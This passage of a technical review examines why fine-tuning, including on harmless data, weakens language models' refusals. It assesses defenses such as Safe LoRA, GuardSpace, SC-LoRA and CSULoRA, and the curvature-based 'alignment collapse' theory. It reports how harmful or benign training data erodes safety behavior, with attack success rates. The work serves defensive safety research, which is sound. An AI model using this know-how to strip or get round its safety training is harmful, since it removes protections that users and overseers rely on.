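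The formula may still help developers decide whether a weaker update is worth trying. Mistral's adapter ended at about 1.5 times the median threshold, and Qwen's at less than half of it. Halving the learning rate on Qwen reduced its already small rise in perplexity from 0.35 to 0.14 but left its HellaSwag accuracy about the same.

The Qwen results also show that forgetting doesn't start abruptly at the threshold. When Xie and Alanwar strengthened the model's weaker updates toward their thresholds, the rise in perplexity grew from 0.35 to 0.99. Keeping an update below its critical strength reduces the risk of an intruder, but strengthening it within that range can still increase forgetting.

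In *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, Wi and Park (2026) cap the adapter's singular values during training instead. The cap is a chosen quantile of the original matrix's singular values, so it also differs between matrices. They report less forgetting than with ordinary LoRA, but their method also pushes the adapter's directions to stay perpendicular to one another, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

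The mathematical argument does little to help choose the limit. It bounds the loss of old knowledge using the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. In a large network, changing the weights in some directions hardly affects the output, so this eigenvalue can be close to zero. The bound then allows a large update to cause almost no forgetting.

### Norm and depth in a simplified model

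Small changes to the weight matrices can accumulate from layer to layer in a deep network. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2026) studies this in a simplified model with one attention head, repeated in every layer, and no feed-forward layers. Tokens gather into clusters as they pass through the network, and the researchers treat a change in these clusters as a stand-in for forgetting.

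In their analysis of update size, every layer receives an independent random adapter. Each of the $L$ layers moves the tokens by about $1/L$ of a full step. Random changes partly cancel, so adapters of size $\eta$ produce a total displacement of about

$$\frac{\sqrt L\,\eta}{L}=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt L}.$$

Koubbi and colleagues proved that the tokens remain near their original cluster when the adapter size $\eta$ is much smaller than $\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, while a lasting displacement appears when $\eta$ is comparable to $\sqrt L$. With 100 layers, adapters of size 1 displace the tokens by 0.1, and adapters of size 10 displace them by 1. If the adapters all moved the tokens in the same direction, size 1 would be enough to displace them by 1.

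How far the tokens then drift depends on the original value matrix, which determines what each token passes on to the others. Let $\lambda_1$ be its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_i$ its other eigenvalues, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\kappa$ the strength of the random changes. The average squared displacement of a token is approximately

$$\sum_{i=2}^{d}\frac{\kappa}{2(\lambda_1-\lambda_i)+d\kappa}.$$

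Directions with eigenvalues close to the largest one drift most. If $d\kappa=0.2$, a direction whose eigenvalue is 0.1 below the largest contributes 5.5 times as much to the drift as one whose eigenvalue is 1 below it.

In the depth result, a small enough fixed change to the value matrix leaves the clusters intact for a while, but under certain conditions some tokens eventually leave them. This can happen because a slight difference in growth rate compounds with depth. If one direction grows as $e^{t}$ and another as $e^{0.99t}$, where $t$ is depth, their ratio is only 1.1 at $t=10$ but about 20 at $t=300$.

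Koubbi and colleagues compared these ideas using Qwen3-0.6B. When they added random matrices to its weights, the loss rose sharply as the matrices' Frobenius norm grew, and the curves were nearly the same for ranks from 4 to 256. Intruders alone can't easily explain this, because at equal norm the directions in a rank-4 update are about eight times as strong as those in a rank-256 update. The rank-4 update should therefore cross the intruder threshold at a much smaller norm. They did not count intruders, but for these random updates the norm evidently predicted the loss better than rank did.

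In trained adapters, however, rank did affect the amount of forgetting. These adapters also overlapped with the strongest input direction of the value matrices more than chance would predict, especially at low ranks. As training continued, the first layer whose activations differed from the original by more than 20% moved from about layer 28, at the end of the network, to about layer 16. A gradual change throughout the network could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that real models have a sharp depth threshold.

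### Refusals below the threshold

All of these experiments measured general ability or proxies for it, such as perplexity on Wikipedia text, and none tested whether a model still refused harmful requests. The intruder threshold is unlikely to mark the point where refusals begin to fail, because full fine-tuning creates almost no intruders among the strongest directions and yet weakened refusals more than LoRA did in the experiments by Guo and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues. Refusals may depend on a few sensitive directions that an update can disturb long before it creates a new dominant one.

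## Whether overlap with earlier updates predicts loss

If refusals can fail well below the intruder threshold, the direction of an update may matter more than its strength. One hypothesis is that later fine-tuning weakens refusals to the extent that it moves the weights along the same directions as safety training did, so the overlap between the two updates would predict the loss. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this idea and found no directions that served safety alone. Yet several methods that restrict the direction of an update appear to preserve refusals with little downside.

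### Computing a safety subspace

Many developers release both a base model and the chat model they made from it. For each weight matrix, the difference

$$\Delta_S = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

contains everything that chat and safety training changed. Its $k$ strongest output directions, collected as the columns of $U_k$, span the candidate safety subspace, and $P = U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto it. Any later update then splits into two parts:

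$$\Delta W = P\,\Delta W + (I-P)\,\Delta W.$$

Projecting the update onto the subspace keeps the part inside it, and projecting the update away from the subspace keeps the rest. For example, if the subspace is the single direction $(1, 0)$, projecting a column $(3, 4)$ of the update onto it gives $(3, 0)$, and projecting the column away from it gives $(0, 4)$. The part inside the subspace holds 9/25, or 36%, of the column's energy (its squared length). If the subspace had 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions, an update unrelated to it would have 25% of its energy inside the subspace on average.

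This overlap differs from the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured, which compared safety updates with the original weights. Overlap with $\Delta_S$ has two weaknesses. Chat training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so $\Delta_S$ includes both changes. Overlap also ignores sign, because $-\Delta_S$ has the same singular directions as $\Delta_S$. An update that exactly reversed the safety training would therefore have an overlap of 1 with it, as would one that repeated it.

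### Useful and harmful learning in the same directions

Ponkshe and colleagues fully fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The training data were 20,000 math problems as useful data, 4,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, and a mixture with 20% harmful examples. They projected each update, measured accuracy on GSM8K, and scored harmfulness on AdvBench from 1 to 5. As controls, they used random subspaces of the same dimension, built from either randomly chosen singular directions of $\Delta_S$ or a random matrix.

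The strongest alignment directions held no more of an update's energy than the random ones, whether the data were useful or harmful, but the part of the update in the alignment directions had more effect. The table shows how much of the full update's effect remained when the researchers kept only a quarter of the directions, with random singular directions of $\Delta_S$ as the control. The percentages are calculated from the published scores.

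| Model | Math gain, strongest | Math gain, random | Added harm, strongest | Added harm, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35 | 13 | 39 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43 | 21 | 46 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27 | 18 | 35 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14 | 32 | 17 |
| Llama-2-7B | 40 | 30 | 36 | 10 |

The strongest directions preserved more of the harm than random ones did in every model, and more of the math gain in four of the five, so they are not specific to safety. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is simply more sensitive to changes along them. The two kinds of learning may still differ somewhat, because in four models the strongest directions had a larger advantage for harm than for math. On Llama-2-7B, the advantage was 26 percentage points for harm and 10 for math. However, the math figures are rough, because the paper rounds accuracy to whole percentage points and the full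 gain was only 7 points on Qwen2.5-7B.

With the mixed data, the researchers tried to remove the harmful part of the update by projecting it away from the strongest alignment directions. Accuracy and harmfulness fell together, but accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. These results come from the plotted curves, since the accompanying tables appear to list scores for the parts kept. In those tables, Llama-2-7B had a harmfulness score of 1.91 and an accuracy of 23% whether the researchers kept the strongest quarter of the directions or a random quarter, so the strongest directions were no longer more harmful than random ones.

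General damage to the models doesn't explain these results. In the two models the researchers checked, MMLU scores barely changed and the models still answered about 95% of harmless questions. The pattern also held when they projected one layer at a time or used direct preference optimization for the safety training.

Next, the researchers measured the overlap between the strongest directions of the chat, harmful and math updates. If safety had its own directions, the chat and harmful updates should have overlapped most, because they change safety in opposite ways. All three pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, but the chat and harmful updates were not the closest pair in any layer of any model. The harmful and math updates overlapped more, perhaps partly because both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings. That explanation does not fit a second version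 of the experiment, in which they replaced chat training with training on safe answers alone. In that version, the math update overlapped most with the safety update.

Ponkshe and colleagues found the same lack of separation in the models' activations: those from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from math problems. But two groups of activations can vary along the same directions and still be easy to tell apart if their averages differ. The probes Cao and colleagues trained did separate harmful from harmless requests, so shared directions do not mean that the model fails to distinguish the two. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing particular activations can control refusals in a given model. They reject the stronger claim that safety has its own stable subspace, which developers could edit without affecting other abilities.

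### Safe LoRA's projection

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the best-known defense built on the weight difference, starts from almost the opposite hypothesis, that an update is dangerous when it deviates from the alignment directions. After ordinary LoRA training, the method projects the update onto the subspace of those directions, but only in layers where the cosine between the update and its projection is below a threshold. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%. After training on 100 harmful examples and projection, the Llama 2 model scored 1.055 for harmfulness, where 1 is the safest possible score.

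The default formula does more than project. It multiplies the update by

$$C = \frac{\Delta_S\Delta_S^\top}{\|\Delta_S\|_F},$$

which scales the part along the $i$-th output direction by $s_i^2/\|\Delta_S\|_F$, where $s_i$ is a singular value of $\Delta_S$. A true projection would multiply each part by 1 or 0. Suppose $\Delta_S$ has a Frobenius norm of 5, spread evenly over 4,096 directions. Every factor is then $5/4{,}096$, or about 0.001, and the "projection" practically deletes the update in that layer. Real weight differences are less even, but no factor can exceed the largest singular value of $\Delta_S$.

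The exact projector, $\Delta_S(\Delta_S^\top\Delta_S)^{-1}\Delta_S^\top$, equals the identity matrix when $\Delta_S$ is square and has full rank, so applying it changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues introduced the default as a faster approximation, and it also gave a slightly better balance between safety and usefulness.

Random controls are essential for judging such a method. When Ponkshe and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on harmful data, its harmfulness score rose to 3.41. Keeping only the strongest quarter of the alignment directions lowered the score to 2.34, but keeping a random quarter lowered it further, to 1.91. Without the random control, the drop to 2.34 would seem to support Safe LoRA's hypothesis.

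### Other ways to choose the directions

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, choose directions from the model's inputs instead of a weight difference. They pass 520 harmful prompts through the model and find the input directions that these prompts leave unused in each layer. Their method, GuardSpace, trains adapters of the form $BAP$, where $P$ now projects onto those directions. A harmful input $x$ from the sample has $Px = 0$, so the adapter does not change the layer's response to it, much as AlphaEdit's projection protects existing facts. In practice, $Px$ is probably only close to zero. Even at ten tokens each, 520 prompts supply 5,200 input vectors to a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, so few directions are likely to be completely unused.

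GuardSpace also starts the adapters from the parts of the original weights that matter least for harmful prompts, but the projector reduced harmful responses much more than these starting values did. With 10% harmful examples in the training data, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 3.6% of test requests under the full method, 5.2% without the starting values and 52.0% without the projector. The projector also has to be built from enough harmful prompts. The rate was 24.8% with 120 prompts, but about 4 to 6% with more than 220.

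Luo, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *SC-LoRA*, restrict only the starting point. They calculate $C_+$ from a layer's outputs on the new task and $C_-$ from its outputs on examples of refusals. They then take the strongest directions of

$$(1-\beta)\,C_+ - \beta\,C_-$$

as the starting columns of LoRA's $B$. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on avoiding the directions that refusals use. Training can later leave the chosen subspace, and Luo and colleagues note that protection may weaken over longer or harder training.

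Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, return to the weight difference but use both its input and its output directions. These divide a trained LoRA update into four blocks. CSULoRA keeps the block that lies inside the alignment subspace on both sides and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b/E_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad E_{\text{ref}} = E_{\text{kept}} + 0.05\,E_{\text{total}},$$

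where $E_b$ is the energy of block $b$. A block that contains a large share of the update's energy therefore shrinks more, by up to a factor of 21.

The table compares these methods with ordinary LoRA when 1% to 10% of the training examples were harmful. All figures are percentages. The task is GSM8K for the Llama 2 rows and the instruction-following test IFEval for the others. The papers measure harmful responses differently, so figures are comparable only within a row, or between rows on the same model from the same paper.

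| Method | Model | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, method | Task, LoRA | Task, method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, tested by Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 23.6 |
| GuardSpace | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 56.0 | 3.6 | 23.8 | 28.0 |
| SC-LoRA, $\beta = 0.9$ | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.5 | 1.2 | 41.9 | 45.3 |
| Safe LoRA, tested by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6 | 62.1 | 83.0 | 80.9 |
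| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B | 60.6 | 1.7 | 83.0 | 79.2 |
| Safe LoRA, tested by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 48.9 | 4.0 | 84.4 | 85.1 |
| CSULoRA | Gemma-3-4B | 48.9 | 1.4 | 84.4 | 85.8 |

### Tests by other researchers

The results for GuardSpace, SC-LoRA and CSULoRA come from their own developers. Safe LoRA has had more outside testing, with mixed results. In the table, it made no improvement on Llama-3.2-3B but removed most of the harm on Gemma-3-4B. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) found that Safe LoRA's performance also depends on the aligned model used as a reference. Mistral-7B-Instruct gave poor results in that role, so the researchers used Zephyr-7B instead.

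In the most independent test, Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless data and compared the most accurate LoRA and SafeLoRA checkpoints of each. On the two tasks whose answers include reasoning, GSM8K and science questions, SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful responses than LoRA in six of eight comparisons but was less accurate in five. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, harmful responses fell from 6.9% with LoRA to 3.2% with SafeLoRA, and accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. On the science questions, the same model was less accurate with SafeLoRA (69.9% against 74.1%) and more harmful (6.7% against 3.6%).

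A related method, SaLoRA, keeps the adapter's effect orthogonal to features that the model uses for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that it worked well when the fine-tuning data was harmless. A Llama model then refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% for LoRA. When 5% of the examples were harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on Llama and 88% on Qwen, compared with 94 to 96% for LoRA.

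*Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) chooses which layers to prune by treating the distance between an update and its projection onto the alignment subspace as a sign of lost alignment. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested the method, attack success remained above 50% on both models. If that distance reliably identified harmful layers, pruning them should have reduced attack success more.

### Would a smaller update do as well?

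The main comparisons test these defenses against full-strength LoRA and rival methods, but not against a LoRA update scaled down to the same norm. That control matters because Kim and colleagues recovered some refusals just by halving an update, with little loss on ordinary tasks.

CSULoRA's results are especially hard to interpret without a comparison to a uniformly weaker update. If the four blocks had equal energy, the formula would multiply three of them by 0.55, reducing the norm of the whole update to 69% of its original value. On Llama-3.2-3B, CSULoRA kept 60% of LoRA's gain in instruction following, but a uniformly weaker update might have done the same. On Gemma, CSULoRA scored above LoRA, but weaker training sometimes raises scores too. In Xie and Alanwar's Mistral experiment, halving the learning rate improved math accuracy.

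Luo and colleagues come closest to running the missing control, with LoRA trained at three learning rates. At the lowest rate, LoRA was about as safe as SC-LoRA, with 1.2% of its answers rated most harmful, but it scored 31.7% on GSM8K, compared with SC-LoRA's 45.3%. In this experiment, choosing the starting directions worked better than lowering the learning rate. But the comparison used one seed and one pass through the data, and LoRA at the lowest rate might have learned more with further passes.

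The size of the update is also unlikely to explain GuardSpace's result. If it did, shrinking LoRA's update would have to remove nearly all of the added harm and also raise math accuracy by 4 points. We can't rule this out without a direct test, but the projector's large effect makes it likely that the update's direction contributed.

### Steele's law of rank and angle

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, proposes a formula for how geometry affects forgetting between successive tasks. It uses $\theta_1$, the smallest principal angle between the subspaces that the two tasks' gradients span:

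$$\text{forgetting} = a\,(1-\cos^2\theta_1) + b.$$

On synthetic tasks, the fitted values were $a = 1.93$ and $b = -0.07$, and the geometric term correlated with forgetting at 0.994. Because $a$ is positive, forgetting rises as the angle between the tasks grows, from 0.41 at 30 degrees to 1.86 at 90 degrees, whereas the overlap hypothesis predicts that it should fall.

The mathematical argument does not support this sign. Steele first derives a bound that contains $\cos\theta_1$ and therefore falls as the angle grows, then replaces it in the next line with one that rises, without a connecting step. Steele says that the sign comes from the fitted data, and suggests that more distinct tasks were also more difficult and more easily forgotten. The synthetic tasks were gradient matrices constructed to have chosen angles, and the paper does not explain how it calculated forgetting from them. The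 close fit may therefore reflect how the matrices were constructed more than what happens in a trained network.

Rank made almost no difference on the synthetic tasks. Across ranks from 1 to 32, forgetting varied by less than 1% of its average. The evidence from real tasks is weaker:

| Rank | Forgetting, image tasks | Forgetting, language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| 8 | 13.5 | 11.1 |
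| 16 | 12.7 | 10.8 |

On the image tasks, forgetting was more than 1.5 times as high at rank 8 as at rank 4. LoRA's $\alpha$ was 16 at every rank, so the scaling factor $\alpha/r$ fell from 4 to 1 as the rank rose from 4 to 16, which could have hidden some of the effect of rank.

Steele argues that rank matters only when two tasks are similar, at angles below about 38 degrees. This would reconcile the result with Biderman and colleagues' finding that forgetting increased with rank. But the real tasks were 45 to 71 degrees apart, so those experiments did not test the proposed boundary.

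The real tasks don't clearly support the law's sign either. Across pairs of image tasks, angle and forgetting had a correlation of −0.51, so pairs separated by larger angles showed less forgetting, as the overlap hypothesis predicts. Steele explains this by saying that similar tasks transfer more easily and so suffer less forgetting, but that would make the correlation positive. An analysis by layer did give a positive correlation, of 0.53. With only eight to ten task pairs, neither figure is reliable.

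Steele also compared LoRA with O-LoRA, which pushes the updates for different tasks to be orthogonal. Forgetting was 13.5% with LoRA and 12.9% with O-LoRA, a difference well within the noise. But O-LoRA hardly changed the average angle, which was about 60 degrees for both methods, so the comparison can't show whether greater separation would have reduced forgetting. Separate adapters for each task caused no forgetting. Steele describes them as perfectly orthogonal, although the fitted law predicts the most forgetting for orthogonal tasks.

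### What could reconcile the results

Ponkshe and colleagues measured overlap between the output directions of updates, while GuardSpace restricts the inputs to which an update responds. These two approaches can lead to opposite predictions about whether safety behavior survives. Suppose safety training mainly changed a layer's output along direction $a$, and a later update is $ac^\top$, where $c$ is perpendicular to every harmful input. The output directions overlap completely, but the update doesn't change the layer's response to harmful prompts, so refusals can remain intact.

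GuardSpace also doesn't require a subspace that serves only safety. The strongest directions may serve many abilities, as Ponkshe and colleagues found, while the weaker ones leave enough room to learn a new task. This is plausible because experiments on intrinsic dimension show that many tasks can be learned by training few parameters. If this explanation is correct, protecting many behaviors at once should leave little room and reduce accuracy on the new task. GuardSpace's accuracy stayed stable as the number of harmful prompts grew, but those experiments protected only refusals.

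To separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size, researchers could scale three versions of one trained update to the same norm: the original, its projection based on the alignment directions, and a random projection of the same rank. They would need to compare refusals at equal task accuracy on several models. If the random projection protected refusals equally well, using the alignment directions would give no extra protection. Weighting the overlap by Fisher information would also distinguish directions that refusals are sensitive to from those that merely overlap.

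Steele's result needs a different control because the angle between tasks varied along with their difficulty. Researchers could train a small network from scratch on one task and then on rotated copies of a second. Rotation changes the angle between the tasks' inputs but keeps the second task equally hard for a network with no preferred directions, so any remaining trend in forgetting would come from the angle.

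## Curvature and updates that start out orthogonal

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless data weaken refusals because the direction of training changes along the way. They suggest that the weights first move in directions that hardly affect refusals, so a check for overlap at that point would suggest little risk. The curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path toward directions that refusals depend on. From this they derive a law in which early damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so training twice as long would do 16 times the damage.

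Damage here means the drop in the average log-probability of ideal responses, such as refusals of harmful requests. Near the starting weights, it is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in all the model's weights, written as one vector, and $F$ is the Fisher information for the ideal responses. Liu and colleagues' estimate of general forgetting has the same form.

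### Why a random update should do little harm

Suppose a model has $n$ weights and its refusals are sensitive to only $d$ directions among them. An update in a random direction has on average $d/n$ of its squared length in the sensitive directions. With 3 billion weights and 3,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in a million. For a small random update of length $\eta$, the average damage is about

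$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\operatorname{tr}(F),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(F)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $F$. A random update can still destroy refusals if it is large enough, as Kim and colleagues' noise did.

Real fine-tuning does much more harm than this estimate suggests, sometimes after only 100 examples. Springer and colleagues conclude that its updates are not random with respect to safety, and that analyzing only the starting point will miss how they become harmful.

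### How the path can bend

Let $g$ be the gradient of the new task's loss at the start of training, and $H$ the matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. Let $P$ project onto the $d$ most sensitive directions, the leading eigenvectors of $F$. The theory requires three conditions:

1. Sensitivity is concentrated. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to almost nothing.
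2. The gradient starts out nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions, so $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$.
3. Curvature couples the new task to the sensitive directions, so $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$. The factor $F^{1/2}$ gives more weight to more sensitive directions.

The derivation treats training as gradient flow, in which the weights move continuously at velocity $-g$. Moving along $-g$ changes the gradient at the rate $-Hg$, so the velocity itself changes at the rate $Hg$. As with a car that accelerates steadily, the distance due to this change grows with the square of time:

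$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)=-tg+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg+\dots$$

If $Pg$ is zero, the first term contributes nothing in the sensitive directions, and the displacement there is $\tfrac{t^2}{2}PHg$. Putting this into the formula for damage gives at least

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\Big)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8},$$

apart from the terms left out of both approximations. If the gradient pointed partly into the sensitive directions from the start, the displacement would grow with $t$ and the damage with $t^2$. Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by only 4.

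A model with two weights shows the bending. Suppose the new task's loss is $-x-xy$, both weights start at zero, and refusals depend only on $y$, with a sensitivity of 100, so the damage to them is $\tfrac12\times100\times y^2$. At first only $x$ moves, because the loss's slope in $y$ is $-x$, which starts at zero. As $x$ grows, increasing $y$ also lowers the loss, so $y$ grows, reaching about $t^2/2$ at time $t$. At $t=0.1$, $y$ is about 0.005 and the damage is about 0.00125. At $t=0.2$, $y$ is about 0.02 and the damage is about 0.02, or 16 times as much.

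### Gaps in the fourth-power law

In their main text, Springer and colleagues state that damage is proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, but the proof in their appendix gives $\gamma^2t^4$. The appendix is right, because $\gamma$ already contains the factor $F^{1/2}$. In the two-weight example, $\gamma=\sqrt{100}\times1=10$, and $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives the correct damage. Multiplying by $\lambda$ again would make it 100 times too large.

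This error doesn't affect the exponent, but it does affect the estimate of how much protection flatter curvature would give. If $\lambda$ fell by a factor of 100 and everything else stayed the same, training could run about 3.2 times as long before doing the same damage, since $3.2^4$ is roughly 100. With the extra factor, the estimate would be 10 times instead of 3.2.

The proof also has a more serious problem. The formula for damage is an approximation whose error can grow with the cube of the total distance moved, and that distance grows with $t$. The guaranteed damage is therefore only

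$$\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}-Ct^3$$

for some constant $C$. At short times $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$, so the guarantee is negative just where the law should apply. If both coefficients were 1, it would be $0.0001-0.001$ at $t=0.1$. Any small overlap at the start adds a similar difficulty, since it contributes a displacement proportional to $t$ that could at first cancel the one from curvature.

The fourth power can survive in one special case, when refusals have exactly zero sensitivity along $g$. The $t^3$ term must then vanish, because the damage can't be negative whichever way the weights move. But other $t^4$ terms then matter too, and they could partly cancel the one in the proof. The bending is a real effect of gradient flow, so the idea is plausible even though the proof doesn't establish the law in general.

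### Where the assumptions may fail

The theory also assumes that the model starts with perfect alignment, in which it already gives every ideal response its ideal probability. Springer and colleagues note that a weaker assumption is enough, but that assumption is itself the lower bound on damage that the proof needs. In another appendix they let the sensitive directions rotate during training. The law then holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

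Gradient flow also describes Adam poorly. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so its updates can have a component along the sensitive directions from the first step, even if the gradient has none. Early damage would then grow as $t^2$.

Springer and colleagues also conclude that projecting updates away from sensitive directions protects only temporarily, but their theorem doesn't establish this for methods that keep the projection in place throughout training. If $P$ projects onto the protected directions and the weights follow $-(I-P)g$ instead of $-g$, they never move along those directions, however strong the curvature. GuardSpace uses a fixed projector like this. Such a method could still fail if refusals became sensitive to new directions. Sun and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem with factual questions, where their projection helped only when they kept recomputing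 its directions.

The law is attractive mainly because it would explain why refusals can seem stable and then collapse, but a simpler account also predicts a slow start. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) calculates how one small training step changes the probability $p$ that the model gives an aligned response. It splits the change into a pull from the new data and a rebound against the model's current behavior. The rebound is stronger when the model's responses are less varied. Both parts are proportional to the learning rate and to $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when the model refuses 99% of the time and 0.25 when it refuses half the time. All else equal, refusals would disappear about 25 times faster at the halfway point than at the start, even if the path didn't bend.

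### Flat curvature in models that refuse reliably

The same factor makes it hard to combine near-perfect refusal with sharp curvature. If a model can only refuse or comply, the Fisher information for its log-odds of refusing is $p(1-p)$, which falls to about 0.001 when the model refuses 99.9% of the time. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that extra safety training shrank the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold. Real models can word a refusal in many ways, so their curvature need not vanish.

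Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still removed most of those refusals despite the flatness, probably because flatness at the starting point describes only small movements. Once a larger update lowers $p$, sensitivity rises again and further training does more damage. Springer and colleagues' formula uses the Fisher information from the start of training, so it would not account for this acceleration.

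*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fine-tuning changes the pattern of curvature little, but it can't rule out the changes in strength that Guo and colleagues report. Bach and colleagues mapped the loss of Llama 3 8B before and after fine-tuning by changing its weights in small steps along two directions. By their measure, the pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general instructions. The measure is based on a correlation, so it would show no change if curvature grew by the same factor everywhere.

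### Seven datasets and two models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were ordinary tasks: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random Alpaca instructions and 100 random math problems from GSM8K. They call another three "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice and "Alpaca Top 100", which contains ordinary instructions whose gradients resemble those of harmful data. The last dataset contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. A language model rated the tuned models' responses to AdvBench's harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

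| Training data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, full | Llama, LoRA | Llama, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Financial advice | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
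| Harmful requests | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Springer and colleagues describe the loss of safety as unavoidable, but LoRA training on SamSum or GSM8K left Llama's score practically unchanged. The table is also a weak basis for ranking LoRA against full fine-tuning, because both used the same learning rate on each model, although LoRA usually needs a much higher one, and LoRA trained for three passes while full fine-tuning trained for one. Even so, neither method was consistently safer, since on Llama LoRA did less damage with the ordinary tasks but more with the financial advice and the harmful requests.

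These runs did not test the fourth-power law, because harmfulness was scored only at the end. One could test it by measuring how far the log-probability of refusals has dropped at many early checkpoints and checking whether doubling the training time multiplies that drop by about 16 or about 4.

Nor did Springer and colleagues measure the coupling $\gamma$. They describe the curvature calculation as computationally prohibitive. That is true of the full matrix $H$, but the condition needs only its product with one vector, which two gradients can approximate:

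$$Hg\approx\frac{g(\theta+hg)-g(\theta)}{h}$$

for a small number $h$.

### A Fisher-weighted overlap score

Instead, the experiments tested whether a finished update overlaps with the sensitive directions. The Fisher information for a single 2,048 by 2,048 matrix would have more than 17 trillion entries, so Springer and colleagues used a random matrix $R$ to compress each update to 4,096 numbers. They calculated the overlap score

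$$\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big)^\top F\,\big(R\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)\big),$$

where $F$ now describes sensitivity in the compressed space, estimated from 100 safe responses. Unlike the projections in the previous section, the score gives more weight to directions that affect those responses more.

The eigenvalues of $F$ fell off quickly in every kind of matrix, as the theory requires. Part of this pattern comes from the method, since an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. Springer and colleagues also did not compare safety with other abilities. Guo and colleagues, who compared refusals with science questions, give better evidence that safety is unusually concentrated.

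Under full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the risky datasets from the ordinary ones. Financial and medical advice scored about as high as the harmful requests, while the ordinary tasks scored much lower. But the advice datasets contain bad advice, so they aren't examples of harmless data that damage safety. The exception was Alpaca Top 100, the only dataset in the middle group with harmless content. It raised Llama's harmfulness to 3.70, yet its score did not clearly differ from those of the ordinary tasks. Springer and colleagues suspect noise from the compression or the variety of Alpaca's instructions.

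GSM8K on Qwen is another poor fit. Its overlap score was low, like those of the other ordinary tasks, but full fine-tuning on it raised harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.98 from openly harmful data. The score therefore seems to reflect the kind of data better than the harm caused by fine-tuning on it.

The score also depends on both the direction and the size of the update, so the risky datasets might score higher only because they produced larger updates. Dividing by $\|\Delta W\|_F^2$ would isolate the direction. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small network, weight change weighted by Fisher information predicted forgetting no better than the spectral norm did.

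Even a perfect score of this kind could not show that curvature had changed the update's direction during training, since a finished update can overlap with sensitive directions from the start or drift into them later. Springer and colleagues propose the score as a warning before deployment. It could work for that, but not as a warning before training, because it requires the finished weights.

### Failure of the score under LoRA

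With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Intruder dimensions may change the model's main directions, so sensitivities estimated before training no longer apply. LoRA's restricted form may also strengthen the curvature coupling.

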